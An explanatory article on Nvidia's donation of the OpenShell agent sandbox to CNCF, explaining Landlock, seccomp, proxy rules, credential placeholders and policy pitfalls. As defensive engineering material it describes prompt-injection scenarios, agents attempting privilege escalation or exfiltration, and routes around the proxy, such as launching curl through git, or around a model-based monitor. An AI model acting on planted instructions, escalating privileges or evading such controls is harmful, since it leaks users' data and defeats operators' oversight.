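# Nvidia's donation of OpenShell and the Jensen Huang controversy that overshadowed it

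## The announcement of 10 November 2026 and the terms it uses

On 10 November 2026 Nvidia donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation. OpenShell is open-source software that runs AI agents in isolation and enforces rules on what they may do. Two days later Nvidia announced the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). On 13 November Kelly (2026) reported for the trade site ITPro, in *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia*, that controversy around Huang had overshadowed the donation. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, and Nvidia announced the decision the same day.

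### What Nvidia announced at KubeCon

KubeCon + CloudNativeCon is the main conference for people who build and use Kubernetes, the open-source software that places and manages applications across many computers. Nvidia timed a batch of announcements for it, which Barkley (2026), in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, laid out on the company's blog:

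- OpenShell, the donated software, is for securing and governing AI agents.
- Agent Substrate, a framework that Google leads and to which Nvidia now contributes, is for running large numbers of long-lived agents on Kubernetes without reserving computing power for the idle ones.
- NVIDIA Kubernetes Engine (NVKE) and NVIDIA Kubernetes Recipes (NVKR) are for companies that want to offer Kubernetes as a managed service on machines with GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation.
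- NVIDIA Snapshot is for bringing extra copies of an AI model into service within seconds, by restoring a saved running state instead of loading the model afresh.

OpenShell was the only project Nvidia donated in this announcement. Agent Substrate began at Google, and *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) announced on 5 November, five days before Nvidia's post, that the foundation had accepted it. NVKE, NVKR and Snapshot are new open-source projects that Nvidia published under its own direction, the first two as a public preview. Nvidia and Google are also working on using OpenShell and Agent Substrate together.

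In *Nvidia donates OpenShell to CNCF as it backs agent scale*, published on the trade site IT Brief, Sugue (2026) interpreted the package as Nvidia's attempt to extend its influence from chips into the software that operates AI services. The list partly supports this interpretation, since the three tools that Nvidia did not donate all make it easier to run AI on GPUs, which Nvidia sells. OpenShell is less closely connected to the chip business.

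In a press release that day, CNCF (2026) named OpenShell and Agent Substrate among the new Sandbox projects that brought its portfolio to 231. The CNCF Sandbox is the foundation's entry level, and CNCF (2026) describes its projects as experimental and not yet widely tested in production. Barkley states that hundreds of organisations have put OpenShell to use and that the project has received tens of thousands of contributions in less than a year. The two descriptions seem slightly at odds but can both be true, because putting software to use may mean a trial on one engineer's laptop, and Barkley does not explain what counts as a contribution. The name "Sandbox" can also cause confusion, because a sandbox is ordinarily an isolated environment in which a program can do little harm, and OpenShell creates sandboxes of that kind for agents. Admission to the CNCF Sandbox is a matter of project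 governance and is unrelated to such isolation.

### Agents, runtimes and containers

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model acts by itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text. A surrounding program carries out any command in the model's text and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or a person stops it. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, both of which Nvidia lists in OpenShell's documentation, to repair a failing test. The agent opens the relevant files, edits one of them, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps dozens of times. Some agents also start other agents and give each a part of the job, as Nvidia points out in a blog post on OpenShell's design.

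A runtime is the software layer in which another program runs. According to the CNCF glossary entry *Runtime*, it translates the program's commands into operating system actions. This makes a runtime useful for security, because a layer that handles a program's commands can also refuse them. Kubernetes users generally use "the runtime" to mean a container runtime, the software that unpacks and executes containers. OpenShell is a runtime in a wider sense, because it executes and supervises agents.

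A container is a running program that the operating system isolates, limiting what it can do and the resources it may use. It comes with its own set of files, packaged as an image, so it behaves the same way on a laptop and in a data centre. Many containers can run on one machine. The older way to keep applications apart was to give each a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own complete operating system, which uses more memory and starts more slowly. Containers avoid this by sharing one operating system. According to CNCF's *Containers*, another glossary entry, this sharing can make them less secure than the alternatives. A flaw in the shared operating system may let a program in one container reach the others.

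Kubernetes manages large numbers of containers. An operator declares the desired result, for example ten running copies of an online shop, and Kubernetes keeps making changes until the real state matches. Kubernetes' *Overview* explains that the system fits each container onto a machine with enough processor time and memory, restarts containers that fail, and spreads incoming traffic among the copies. Google released it as open source in 2014. Companies that already run their other software on Kubernetes have an obvious reason to run agents there too, which is why agents were a topic at KubeCon. Somebody could in principle review a conventional application's code before it goes into service, but an agent writes part of its code while it is running, so that part can't be reviewed in advance.

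### Open source and open weights

Software is open source when its licence allows anyone to obtain the source code, change it and pass it on. The standard definition is *The Open Source Definition* (2006), from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves licences. It has ten conditions. For instance, the code must be available in the form a programmer would edit, and the licence may not require a royalty for redistributing the program. The licence also may not exclude any group of people or any field of activity, including business.

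None of the ten conditions covers who decides which changes enter the official version. A single company can run an open-source project and reject every outside proposal. Anyone who disagrees may copy the code and develop it separately, but has no vote on the official version. OpenShell was already open source while Nvidia controlled it. The donation moved decisions about the project towards what Barkley describes as the organisations that build OpenShell into their products.

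An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and train further on new data. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly the model's artificial neurons influence one another; training adjusts these numbers step by step to reduce the model's errors, as Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* explains. The training data and the code that processed it usually stay private, and without them nobody outside can repeat the training or trace a bias to its origin. For this reason, the Open Source Initiative does not accept open weights as open-source AI.

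It is easier to find out why a system did something from its source code than from a model's weights. A programmer with OpenShell's source code can find the lines that block a network connection, read them and change them, while someone who downloads a model gets a very long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule. Licences differ as well. Nvidia's *What Are Open Models?* calls "open source" and "open weights" related but not interchangeable, and warns that some open-model licences restrict commercial use. A software licence with such a restriction would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

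OpenShell is conventional software that works with both open and closed models, according to Nvidia's *OpenShell* product page. The donation therefore did not add any open-weight models. Nvidia publishes its open-weight models separately, under names such as Nemotron, and a company can release its software openly while withholding its model weights, or do the reverse.

### Why the limits sit outside the model

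CNCF's *OpenShell on Kubernetes* (2026), a guide for engineers published six days before the donation, briefly explains why agents are risky. Agents run shells (programs that accept typed commands), install software packages, read files and open network connections, often based on text they have just fetched from the internet.

The last item causes the most trouble. A language model receives its user's request, its developer's rules and the contents of a web page all as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from information. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions where an agent will read them, which security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose an agent looks up how to install a library, and the page includes a sentence telling AI agents to first upload the user's password file to a certain address. A person would dismiss the instruction,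 and a model usually will too, but that is weak protection when the agent has a shell, a network connection and permission to read the file, and may visit thousands of pages in a week.

Developers can add a rule to the agent's instructions, such as "never send passwords to anyone", but the model processes that rule as one more piece of text alongside the rest. Training the model to resist such tricks also helps, though the protection still depends on how the model responds to each new case. A limit in the surrounding system doesn't depend on the model's response. If the runtime permits connections to only two approved addresses, the upload fails however the planted sentence affected the model, because the runtime blocks the connection without using the model. Nvidia makes this its central argument for OpenShell, and on the product page it promises enforcement that "cannot be influenced by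 model output". In its blog post on the design, the company compares the arrangement to a browser tab, where a web page can run any code but the browser controls what that code can reach.

Nobody has to attack an agent for this to matter, either. An agent in pursuit of a legitimate goal may delete the wrong directory or send confidential source code to an outside service because that looked like the quickest route. OpenShell's documentation lists four dangers, and each can come about through malice or plain error:

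| Danger | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| Data leaks | Upload source code or internal files to an unauthorised destination |
| Stolen credentials | Read the keys and passwords stored on the machine |
| Unauthorised use of services | Send prompts or data to an AI provider that the organisation has not approved |
| Privilege escalation | Try to gain administrator rights over the machine |

Nvidia acknowledges in the same documentation that agents are most useful when they have the access that makes them dangerous. An agent with no network connection and no files leaks nothing but accomplishes little. Somebody has to write a policy listing the files, programs and destinations that the agent may use, and the protection is only as good as that list. If the policy allows an agent to post to a public code-hosting site, an attacker may persuade it to post something secret there, and the runtime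 could let the message through as permitted traffic. Nvidia's claim in its blog post that an agent cannot leak private data "even if compromised" is therefore too strong. External limits restrict what a misled agent can do, provided that the policy is tight and the enforcing software has no serious flaw, but they do not improve the agent's choices among the actions it is still allowed to take.

### Two details in ITPro's report

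Kelly's article for ITPro did more than any other to link the donation with Huang's fall, but it gets two details wrong. It places the announcement "at KubeCon 2026 in London". The conference took place at the Salt Palace Convention Center in Salt Lake City, Utah, from 9 to 12 November, according to *KubeCon + CloudNativeCon North America*, the page published by its organiser, CNCF. CNCF welcomed OpenShell there on 10 November.

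The other slip is Kelly's description of OpenShell as an "agentic orchestration runtime". In the strict sense used in the Kubernetes documentation, orchestration means carrying out a defined workflow, one step after another. Software that orchestrates agents would decide which agent works on which part of a task and in what order. OpenShell leaves those decisions to others and controls what each agent is allowed to access while it works. Barkley describes it as a runtime for "securing and governing autonomous agents", and Nvidia calls it "the safe, private runtime for autonomous AI agents" on the project's code repository.

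A reader who took Kelly's phrase literally would expect a tool for getting more work out of agents and miss that the software Nvidia donated is meant to restrain them. The confusion is understandable, because OpenShell's gateway creates and manages many sandboxes at once, and people in the industry often use "orchestration" loosely for any such management.

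## How OpenShell isolates an agent from the machine it runs on

Nvidia announced OpenShell, which it described as an early preview, at its GTC conference in March 2026. Alongside it, Nvidia announced NemoClaw, a reference stack (a ready-made combination of programs that other developers can copy).

OpenShell was still early in its development when Nvidia donated it eight months later. Red Hat, which sells OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes, began shipping OpenShell 0.0.85 in September as a "Developer Preview". According to the Agent Security Index, an online catalogue of security tools for agents, version 0.1.6 followed on 27 October and 0.1.7 on 3 November, a week before the donation. By convention, a version number below 1.0 means that an update may break users' set-ups, and 0.1.7 did so for anyone whose tools could only read the older format of the security logs.

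Early releases suited one developer working alone. In the spring, according to Nvidia's *About Gateways and Sandboxes*, cloud gateways were not yet ready for teams to share. Since version 0.1.6, a gateway will not start unless the operator has set up a way to check who is connecting.

### The gateway and its sandboxes

An OpenShell installation has a gateway and any number of sandboxes. The gateway creates and deletes sandboxes, stores policies and credentials, and checks the identity of people who connect. Each sandbox holds an agent and its working files. A program called the supervisor receives the policy from the gateway and enforces it on the agent. In an October blog post on the design, Nvidia (2026) adds a policy prover, which uses formal verification (a mathematical check) to establish that a policy permits no more than the organisation allows.

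The gateway can run on a programmer's laptop or on a distant server. The supervisor always opens the connection to the gateway, according to the May 2026 version of Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works*. The operator therefore doesn't have to open a route into every sandbox. If the supervisor can't fetch an update, it keeps the last valid settings, so the agent stays restricted even when the connection breaks.

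Nvidia divides the life of a sandbox into phases. When a programmer runs the command to create one, the provisioning phase begins, and OpenShell sets up the environment, supplies credentials and applies the programmer's chosen policy or, if there is none, a built-in default. The sandbox is "ready" once the agent is running with every barrier in force. The programmer can then connect to it, copy files in or out and read the logs. If something goes wrong during set-up or later, the sandbox enters the error phase and the programmer has to look in the logs for the cause. In the last phase, deleting, OpenShell frees the computer's resources and erases the credentials. Since version 0.1.6, programmers can also suspend a sandbox and resume it later, which is useful for an agent that works on and off over several days.

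### Landlock and seccomp

Two of the barriers around the agent are features of the Linux kernel that OpenShell switches on. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the processor, memory, disks and network. Ordinary programs have no direct access to these. To open a file or start another program, they make a system call, a request that the kernel either carries out or refuses by returning an error. A limit in the kernel therefore applies equally to a shell command, a Python script and a program the agent has just written.

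Landlock restricts access to files. It works in this order:

1. The policy lists the folders that the agent may only read and those that it may both read and change.
2. A trusted OpenShell process in the sandbox passes this list to the kernel and asks the kernel to apply it.
3. That process launches the agent, which inherits the restrictions, as does every program that the agent starts.
4. Whenever one of these programs tries to open, create or delete a file, the kernel looks for a rule that covers the path. If no rule allows the action, the call fails, even where the ordinary file permissions would have let it through.

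The restrictions must be in place before the agent starts, because Landlock does not revoke access to files that a program already has open. A program can add to its own Landlock restrictions later but can't remove any.

Seccomp (short for "secure computing") restricts which system calls a program can make. Linux has several hundred, and a coding agent needs only some. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at each system call. It checks the call's identifying number and arguments, and its result determines whether the kernel proceeds with the call, returns an error or stops the program. For example, a filter can block the call that attaches a new disk. It can't restrict access to particular files, because it receives only the memory address where a file's name is stored, so OpenShell also needs Landlock. Like Landlock rules, seccomp filters pass to child programs and are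 permanent.

OpenShell also runs the agent as an unprivileged user, an account without administrator rights. Linux divides an administrator's powers into capabilities, such as reconfiguring the network or loading new code into the kernel. On OpenShift, OpenShell drops all of these capabilities and bars the agent's programs from acquiring more, according to an Nvidia installation guide titled *OpenShift*.

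File and process rules are fixed when OpenShell creates the sandbox, so an operator must recreate the sandbox to give the agent access to another folder. Rules on network destinations and model calls can change while the agent works, because a separate program applies them to each request. Nvidia advertises policy updates that "happen live", but this is true only of the network and model-call rules. The restriction on file rules is inconvenient, but if a running process could loosen its own file rules, an attacker who controlled the agent could do the same.

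### A coding agent makes three attempts

An agent assigned to repair a billing program might have a policy that lets it read and write a project folder, `/sandbox/project`, but only read the system folder `/usr`. The programmer might also have carelessly made a personal home folder visible inside the container, but the policy does not mention that folder.

The agent first edits a source file in the project folder. A Landlock rule allows writing there, so the kernel carries out the change. Landlock does not check what the agent writes, so the agent could also have emptied the file. If the agent then tries to modify a shared library in `/usr`, it can read the library but cannot save the change.

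Then the agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction to fetch the programmer's SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers. The key is in the home folder, and no rule allows access to it, so Landlock blocks the read. Nvidia lists Landlock as its defense against this kind of theft. Usually the container would already have stopped it, because the programmer's home folder is not normally among the container's files, but in this case somebody shared too much of the disk with the container.

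Finally, the agent runs `sudo`, the usual Linux command for acting as administrator. A mark on `sudo`'s program file normally makes the kernel run it with the administrator's rights instead of the caller's. OpenShell's settings make the kernel ignore the mark, so `sudo` starts with the agent's own limited rights and fails. If the agent skips `sudo` and makes a privileged system call directly, the seccomp filter rejects the call if it is on the filter's list. Otherwise, the kernel refuses it because the agent's account lacks the necessary capability.

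People can easily misjudge what a policy allows. Red Hat writes that an agent that tries to read `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, will hit "a kernel-level wall". Yet the example policy in the same post seems to make `/etc` readable, in which case Landlock would let the agent read the list. That would do little harm because modern Linux systems store the passwords elsewhere, but the same mistake with another folder could be serious.

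### From one container to separate Pods

OpenShell's design has changed a good deal since March. In the early design, all the components ran inside a single Docker container, where K3s, a small version of Kubernetes, started the sandboxes. This arrangement appears in the project's early description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and in the spring version of Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works*. Installation was easy because developers needed only Docker, the program that ran the container, but the administrative software and the agents shared the same outer container.

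A critique from launch week, *NVIDIA's OpenShell*, praised the design for keeping the policy engine "entirely outside the agent", where a compromised agent could not switch it off. The engine was outside the agent's process, but the proxy that checked the agent's connections was still inside the sandbox.

By May, Nvidia had moved the gateway out of the shared container. It could run directly on a workstation or as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, and it created sandboxes using software already on the machine, including Docker, its competitor Podman, and Kubernetes. In June, Red Hat tested the same sandbox on an OpenShift cluster and on a developer's laptop under Podman, which ran without administrator rights. The supervisor still ran inside every sandbox as the agent's parent process.

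On Kubernetes, OpenShell currently runs the supervisor and the agent in separate Pods. A Pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a machine, and consists of one or more containers. According to Nvidia's *Set Up OpenShell on Kubernetes*, the gateway creates the supervisor's Pod, and a Kubernetes add-on called Agent Sandbox creates the agent's. The supervisor opens an encrypted, authenticated channel to the agent's Pod. A network rule prevents the agent's Pod from opening its own connections, so its outside requests must go through that channel, and the supervisor forwards only the ones it allows. A trusted OpenShell program remains in the agent's Pod, presumably because a process can place Landlock restrictions only on itself and its future children.

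This is safer than the May design, in which an agent that became administrator inside its sandbox might have tampered with the supervisor running alongside it. Now the agent would also have to escape its Pod. The supervisor's Pod can hold secrets that the agent's Pod never receives, such as the password for a company's outgoing proxy.

The separation depends on the cluster enforcing its network rules. Kubernetes accepts these rules even when no installed software enforces them, and a cluster that lacks enforcement shows no obvious sign of it. In that case, the agent may reach the network without going through the supervisor. Nvidia tells operators to check for enforcement before they install OpenShell.

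Nvidia has become stricter about Landlock too. In March, Nvidia's *Support Matrix* listed it as "recommended", which implies a sandbox could start without it. By November, OpenShell on OpenShift checked for both Landlock and the seccomp feature it needs at start-up, and refused to create the sandbox if either was missing. This rules out OpenShift versions 4.16 to 4.18, whose kernels do not include Landlock. Refusing to start seems the right choice, since a programmer could otherwise rely on file restrictions that were not in place.

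### What a shared kernel leaves exposed

In an ordinary OpenShell sandbox, the agent shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, and that kernel enforces the limits on the agent. Nvidia's documentation calls this "kernel-level isolation", which is easy to misread as meaning that the agent has its own kernel.

A flaw in the code behind any system call could therefore let a program escape the container. *The Good, the Bad, and the Container*, by the systems engineer Wiederhake (2026), lists several kernel flaws from that year that let programs escape, including one that had gone unnoticed since 2011.

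Landlock and seccomp reduce this danger. A flaw is harder to exploit if seccomp blocks the system call that leads to it, and many attacks begin with a privilege that OpenShell has already removed. But the agent needs some system calls to do any work, and it can still reach a flaw through one of those. Both barriers are part of the kernel, so an attacker who gains control of the kernel can disable them along with the container's isolation.

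Two claims made for OpenShell therefore go too far. Red Hat says a manipulated agent can bypass controls in the application but not controls in the kernel, which is true only while the kernel has no exploitable flaw. Nvidia, in its marketing material, calls the two mechanisms independent of the container boundary. A mistake in the container's configuration does not switch them off, but a serious kernel flaw could defeat both mechanisms and the container boundary at once.

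This matters more when several customers share a machine. A speaker at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026 pointed out that an overzealous agent may try to become administrator just to finish its task. OpenShell's barriers should stop most such attempts on a laptop, where an escape would expose one person's files. On a shared cloud server, an escape could expose another customer's data. The new Kubernetes design does not remove this risk, because Kubernetes may place the supervisor's Pod on the same machine as the agent's, under the same kernel.

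### Virtual machines, gVisor and MXC

People use "isolated" for several different arrangements, as *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) observes, and each can fail in its own way. The main alternatives to a plain container give the agent a kernel other than the host's.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that breaks that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware. That software has flaws too, but it usually offers an attacker far fewer points of entry than a full Linux kernel does. "MicroVMs" leave out most of the simulated hardware, so they need less memory and start faster than ordinary virtual machines.

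gVisor, which began at Google, takes a middle course. It is a program that behaves like a Linux kernel but runs as an ordinary application. It intercepts the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself, so that only a limited set of requests reaches the real kernel. Programs that make a great many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and a few don't run at all. Bradstock announced CNCF's acceptance of gVisor alongside Agent Substrate, so the foundation now hosts this approach as well as OpenShell's.

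OpenShell's developers offer virtual machines as an option to address the objection about the shared kernel. Nvidia's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* recommends a MicroVM for work that needs "a VM boundary instead of a local container boundary". The current *Support Matrix* lists this option for both Linux and macOS, using each system's built-in virtualisation features. Landlock and seccomp still apply inside the virtual machine, so an attacker would have to get through both layers. When Nvidia added GPU support to Kata Containers, lightweight virtual machines that behave like containers, it called them "a stronger isolation".

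Mac users get part of this benefit automatically. macOS has neither Landlock nor seccomp, so OpenShell uses the kernel of the Linux virtual machine in which Docker Desktop runs containers. An agent that escaped its container would still be inside the virtual machine, though it could reach any folders the user had shared with that machine.

Nvidia also offers a hardware safeguard, the BlueField-4, which is a network card with its own processors. Nvidia says that software called Sentry can run on the card, out of the host's reach, and cut off an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. Such a monitor could keep working after an attacker had taken over the host's kernel, though it would detect the agent's network traffic more readily than what the agent did to local files. Anyone who wants this extra protection has to buy the card, which ties OpenShell more closely to Nvidia's hardware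 business than the free software alone suggests.

Microsoft's MXC (Microsoft eXecution Container) is a toolkit for software developers. According to the entry *OpenShell* in a personal web notebook, its layered policy is similar to OpenShell's and covers files, the network and the user interface. MXC applies the policy through the sandbox that each operating system already provides, so a company whose staff use Windows, Linux and macOS can write one policy for all three. The strength of the barrier then varies with the operating system, whereas OpenShell applies the same Linux barriers everywhere and needs a Linux kernel to do so.

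The same notebook summarises an October discussion of OpenShell on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where many people asked why the software was needed. Some pointed to bubblewrap, a small tool that sets up comparable restrictions on Linux. One commenter had built a similar arrangement from plain Docker and thought OpenShell mostly suited large organisations. The critics have a point about the barriers, since Landlock and seccomp are both years older than OpenShell and a skilled programmer can set them up for one agent without it. OpenShell adds the gateway, which lets an organisation apply its policies to hundreds of sandboxes and keep a record of what was blocked. This is much more useful to a company with many agents than to someone running one on a laptop.

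## How OpenShell controls network traffic, credentials and model calls

Landlock and seccomp limit what an agent can do on its own machine, but most agents also need to reach other machines. OpenShell sends all of an agent's connections through a proxy, a program that receives outgoing requests and forwards the ones it permits. The proxy is part of the supervisor and uses a policy engine to check each new connection against the written rules.

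### The path of an outgoing connection

According to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, an agent can reach only the destinations that its policy lists. If an agent tries to download a software package, for example, the connection goes through these steps:

1. The installer program in the sandbox tries to open a connection.
2. OpenShell intercepts the attempt, identifies the program that made it and passes the request to the proxy.
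3. The proxy gives the policy engine the name of the destination, the port (a number that identifies a service on the destination machine, usually 443 for encrypted web traffic) and the program.
4. The policy engine looks for an entry that covers all three. If there is none, the proxy refuses the connection and logs the host, port, program and reason.
5. If an entry matches, the proxy looks up the destination's numerical address. It refuses to connect if the address belongs to an internal system that the policy does not declare.

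The last step is necessary because the owner of a domain name can point it at any address, even one inside the company's own network. Some addresses stay blocked whatever the policy contains, including the one where cloud servers get their credentials.

An agent in OpenShell cannot bypass the proxy by ignoring the proxy setting, as a program normally could. Under Docker and Podman, OpenShell disables networking in the agent's container and leaves only a private channel to the supervisor. A virtual machine gets no network device.

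To identify a program, OpenShell records a digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, when it first detects the program running. If the file changes later, the proxy denies the connection. This check can't detect changes made before the file's first use.

OpenShell also allows a connection if a listed program started the program making it. Git needs this because it launches a separate helper to talk to web servers. But if a policy lists the agent's own program, such as Claude Code, every tool the agent starts gets the same access. To restrict a destination to one tool, an operator therefore has to list that tool and leave the agent out.

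Nvidia's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, a walkthrough for version 0.1.2, includes a simple check that readers can repeat. Readers give the coding agent Pi access only to the address of a model on their own hardware, then ask it to summarise the page at example.com. Pi reports a connection error, and the log shows the denial.

### Checking each web request

Permission to connect to a server is broad, since the same server may offer both harmless and destructive actions. A web request's method and path help to tell these actions apart. The method is the type of action, such as GET for fetching data, POST for submitting it or DELETE for removing it. The path is the part of the web address after the server's name, and usually identifies the item the request concerns.

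Encryption normally hides both details from anything between the program and the server. To read them, OpenShell creates a temporary certificate authority (an issuer of digital identity certificates) for each sandbox and configures the programs inside to trust it. The agent's program then sets up its encrypted connection with the proxy, which decrypts the request, checks it and encrypts it again for the real server. This doesn't work with a few services, such as those that require the client's own certificate. An operator can turn off decryption for them but loses the finer checks.

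Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference* lists three preset access levels. For ordinary web services, "read-only" permits GET and two other methods that do not change data. "Read-write" adds POST and two methods for updating, but not DELETE, and "full" permits everything. An operator can write individual rules instead. An example in Nvidia's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets an agent change anything in one GitHub repository but only create and edit issues in another. Rules that deny a request take precedence over rules that allow it, so an operator can grant broad access and still prevent the agent from, for example, submitting reviews of proposed code changes, including its own.

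Filtering requests by method and path does not always distinguish reads from deletions. In GraphQL, a query language that GitHub and many other services support, a program can send both as POST requests to the same path, and only the request body differs. OpenShell can parse the body and block a named operation such as `deleteRepository`.

Because of two defaults, a policy can be less strict than it looks. If an entry has no `protocol` line, the proxy applies no method or path rules. If it has a `protocol` line but no `enforcement` line, the proxy logs forbidden requests but forwards them anyway. An example in Nvidia's schema reference is supposed to give read-only access to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, but it omits the `enforcement` line. Under the documented default, the proxy would log an agent's request to publish a package there and let it through.

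### Credentials the agent never receives

Many services require a key or password, and a misled agent could leak any it holds. Nvidia's *Providers* explains that operators store these credentials outside the sandbox, in records called providers. One command can copy an existing key from the programmer's settings into a provider.

The agent's tools then receive a placeholder, a meaningless piece of text, instead of the real key. A tool includes the placeholder in its request as it would a key, and the proxy substitutes the real key just before forwarding the request, so the tool needs no modification. In an example from Nvidia's *Manage Providers and Credentials*, a program searches YouTube with the placeholder in the web address, and the proxy replaces it there.

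The proxy makes this substitution only for the hosts, ports and paths listed in the provider's profile, which describes the service. If an attacker tricks the agent into sending its GitHub key to another permitted site, that site receives the useless placeholder. The proxy must read a request to change it, so it rejects unreadable traffic to services that use stored credentials, unless an operator makes an explicit exception.

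Placeholders protect a key from theft but not from misuse. An agent with a placeholder for a powerful GitHub key can do anything that the key and the policy both permit, so it is still worth limiting the key's rights. Placeholders also don't protect a password that a programmer left in a project file, because the agent can read it directly.

Providers can also widen the network policy. Nvidia's *Providers v2* describes a setting that adds the destinations in a provider's profile to a sandbox's permissions when an operator attaches the provider. This saves work, but editing a profile then changes the access of every sandbox that uses it. Someone who reads only the policy file could miss this, so it is better to query OpenShell for the policy in force.

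### Model calls and the privacy router

Calls to an AI model often contain the agent's whole working context, including source code and private messages. Nvidia has documented two ways of handling these calls.

In the older arrangement, the agent sends its model calls to `https://inference.local`, a special address inside the sandbox. The proxy recognises this address before consulting the policy engine and sends the call through a component called the privacy router. According to Nvidia's *Inference Routing*, the router removes any credentials the agent supplied, adds the real ones and replaces the requested model's name with the one the operator chose. It also drops all but a few approved headers (labelled fields attached to a web request), then forwards the call to the chosen model service. Nvidia's sample code requests a model named "anything", which works because the router overwrites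 the name.

*Inference Routing* describes a gateway as having one provider and one model, which every sandbox on that gateway uses. The privacy router therefore decides less than Nvidia implies by saying that it routes calls according to cost and privacy policy. The operator makes the important decision, which is whether to use a model on the company's own hardware or one in an outside company's cloud. None of the documented steps removes confidential details from the prompt, so a cloud provider receives whatever the agent wrote.

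In the newer arrangement, the agent calls the model service at its ordinary address, as Pi does in the walkthrough. Nvidia's current security guide treats the model service like any other. The agent has no access until an operator attaches a provider and the policy permits both the address and the calling program. The key reaches the service through a placeholder. An earlier version of the guide listed inference as one of four layers of protection, but the current one lists provider credentials instead.

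The newer design lets two sandboxes on the same gateway use different models. It also leaves the model's name in the agent's own settings, so operators seem to have less control than before over whether an agent switches to a more expensive model at the same provider.

### A policy that lets only git reach GitHub

Git is the standard tool for tracking changes to source code, and GitHub is the best-known site for hosting it. The example below shows how the network part of a policy could let git download code from GitHub but not upload any. The text after each `#` is a comment that OpenShell ignores.

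```yaml
network_policies:
  code_host:
    endpoints:
      - host: github.com
        port: 443                # encrypted web traffic
        protocol: rest           # check every request
        enforcement: enforce     # block violations
        rules:
          - allow:               # list the versions
              method: GET
              path: "/**/info/refs*"
          - allow:               # download the files
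              method: POST
              path: "/**/git-upload-pack"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/git       # no other program
```

If the agent runs `git clone` to copy a public repository, git's helper connects to github.com on port 443. The entry matches because git started the helper. The proxy decrypts the traffic and finds a GET request for the list of versions, then a POST request to `git-upload-pack`, the server's name for sending files to a client. The clone succeeds because both requests match a rule. The ready-made "read-only" level would have blocked the clone because it does not include POST. Nvidia's *Default Policy Reference* lists the same two rules for git.

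Next, the agent tries to fetch a page from github.com with `curl`, a general-purpose download tool. The host and port match the rules but the program does not, so the proxy refuses the connection before any request leaves the sandbox. The agent may be able to get around this by having git start `curl`, for instance through a user-defined shortcut, since `curl` would then seem to count as git's child and be allowed to connect. It could still make only the two kinds of request that the rules allow.

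The agent then edits the code and runs `git push` to upload the result. If it has a working credential, git first requests the list of versions, which the policy permits. It then sends a POST request to `git-receive-pack`. No rule covers that path, so the proxy returns an error that describes the violation, and the repository on GitHub is unchanged. Without the `enforcement` line, the upload would have gone through.

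Finally, the agent calls a model at api.anthropic.com. The policy has no entry for that host, so the call fails until the operator attaches a provider for Anthropic or adds an entry by hand. In the older arrangement, a call to `inference.local` would have succeeded under the same policy, because the proxy did not check that address with the policy engine.

### Fixed rules compared with a model's judgement

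These controls are deterministic, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same result. Nvidia contrasts such limits with "behavioral prompts", which work only if the agent follows them.

Another way to supervise an agent is to have a second AI model judge each action before it goes ahead. An attacker may be able to influence what that model reads, for example with a code comment claiming that the security team has approved an upload. The model's answer may also change with the wording of the question. The policy engine compares host names, ports, programs and paths, so such a comment has no effect on it. An operator can also test a rule in advance and expect it to work the same way later.

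A model, on the other hand, can take the meaning of an action into account. It might detect that a file on its way to a permitted address is a list of customers, or that deleting a folder has nothing to do with the task. OpenShell's rules cannot address either concern unless the path or the operation's name reveals it. A company could sensibly use both, with fixed rules as the outer limit and a model to look for suspicious behaviour within it. The fixed rules matter more where one mistake would do serious harm, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until a model allows it.

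### What the rules let through

Nvidia warns that an agent could send its files or conversation history to any approved host. Read-only rules do not fully prevent this, because an agent can put a secret in the URL of a page it requests. An attacker who can see the server's logs could then read the secret.

Large shared services are a particular problem because an attacker can have an account there too. The walkthrough adds raw.githubusercontent.com to Pi's permitted destinations so that it can read one file. Nvidia notes that this opens every repository's files on that host. The entry also grants read-write access, although reading a file requires only read-only access. If Nvidia grants more access than necessary in its own tutorial, busy operators will probably do so too.

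The rules also do not stop an agent from being misled by what it reads. The git policy above allows an agent to clone any public repository, including one where an attacker has planted instructions. Those instructions could lead the agent to add a security hole to the project it is working on. The proxy would not block this, because the agent would only be editing files it is supposed to edit. Someone would have to find the hole by reviewing the code before the company uses it.

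OpenShell's developers have several answers to these problems. The simplest is to write narrower rules. In the git example, an operator could replace the `**` in both paths with the name of one trusted repository, which would block cloning of the attacker's repository.

Nvidia recommends that operators start in log-only mode, study the logged requests, and begin blocking violations once the rules fit. It lists blocking too early as a common mistake because it can interrupt the agent's work. The advice is practical, but method and path rules give no protection during the trial, so it would be wise to run it without valuable data or powerful keys.

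Human approval covers cases that the policy's author did not foresee. When an agent tries to reach an unlisted destination, the proxy blocks the attempt and OpenShell shows it to the operator. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the destination to that sandbox's policy, where it stays until somebody deletes the sandbox. This works well for occasional requests, but an operator who sees dozens a day may start approving them without much thought, and each approval gives the agent another destination it can reach.

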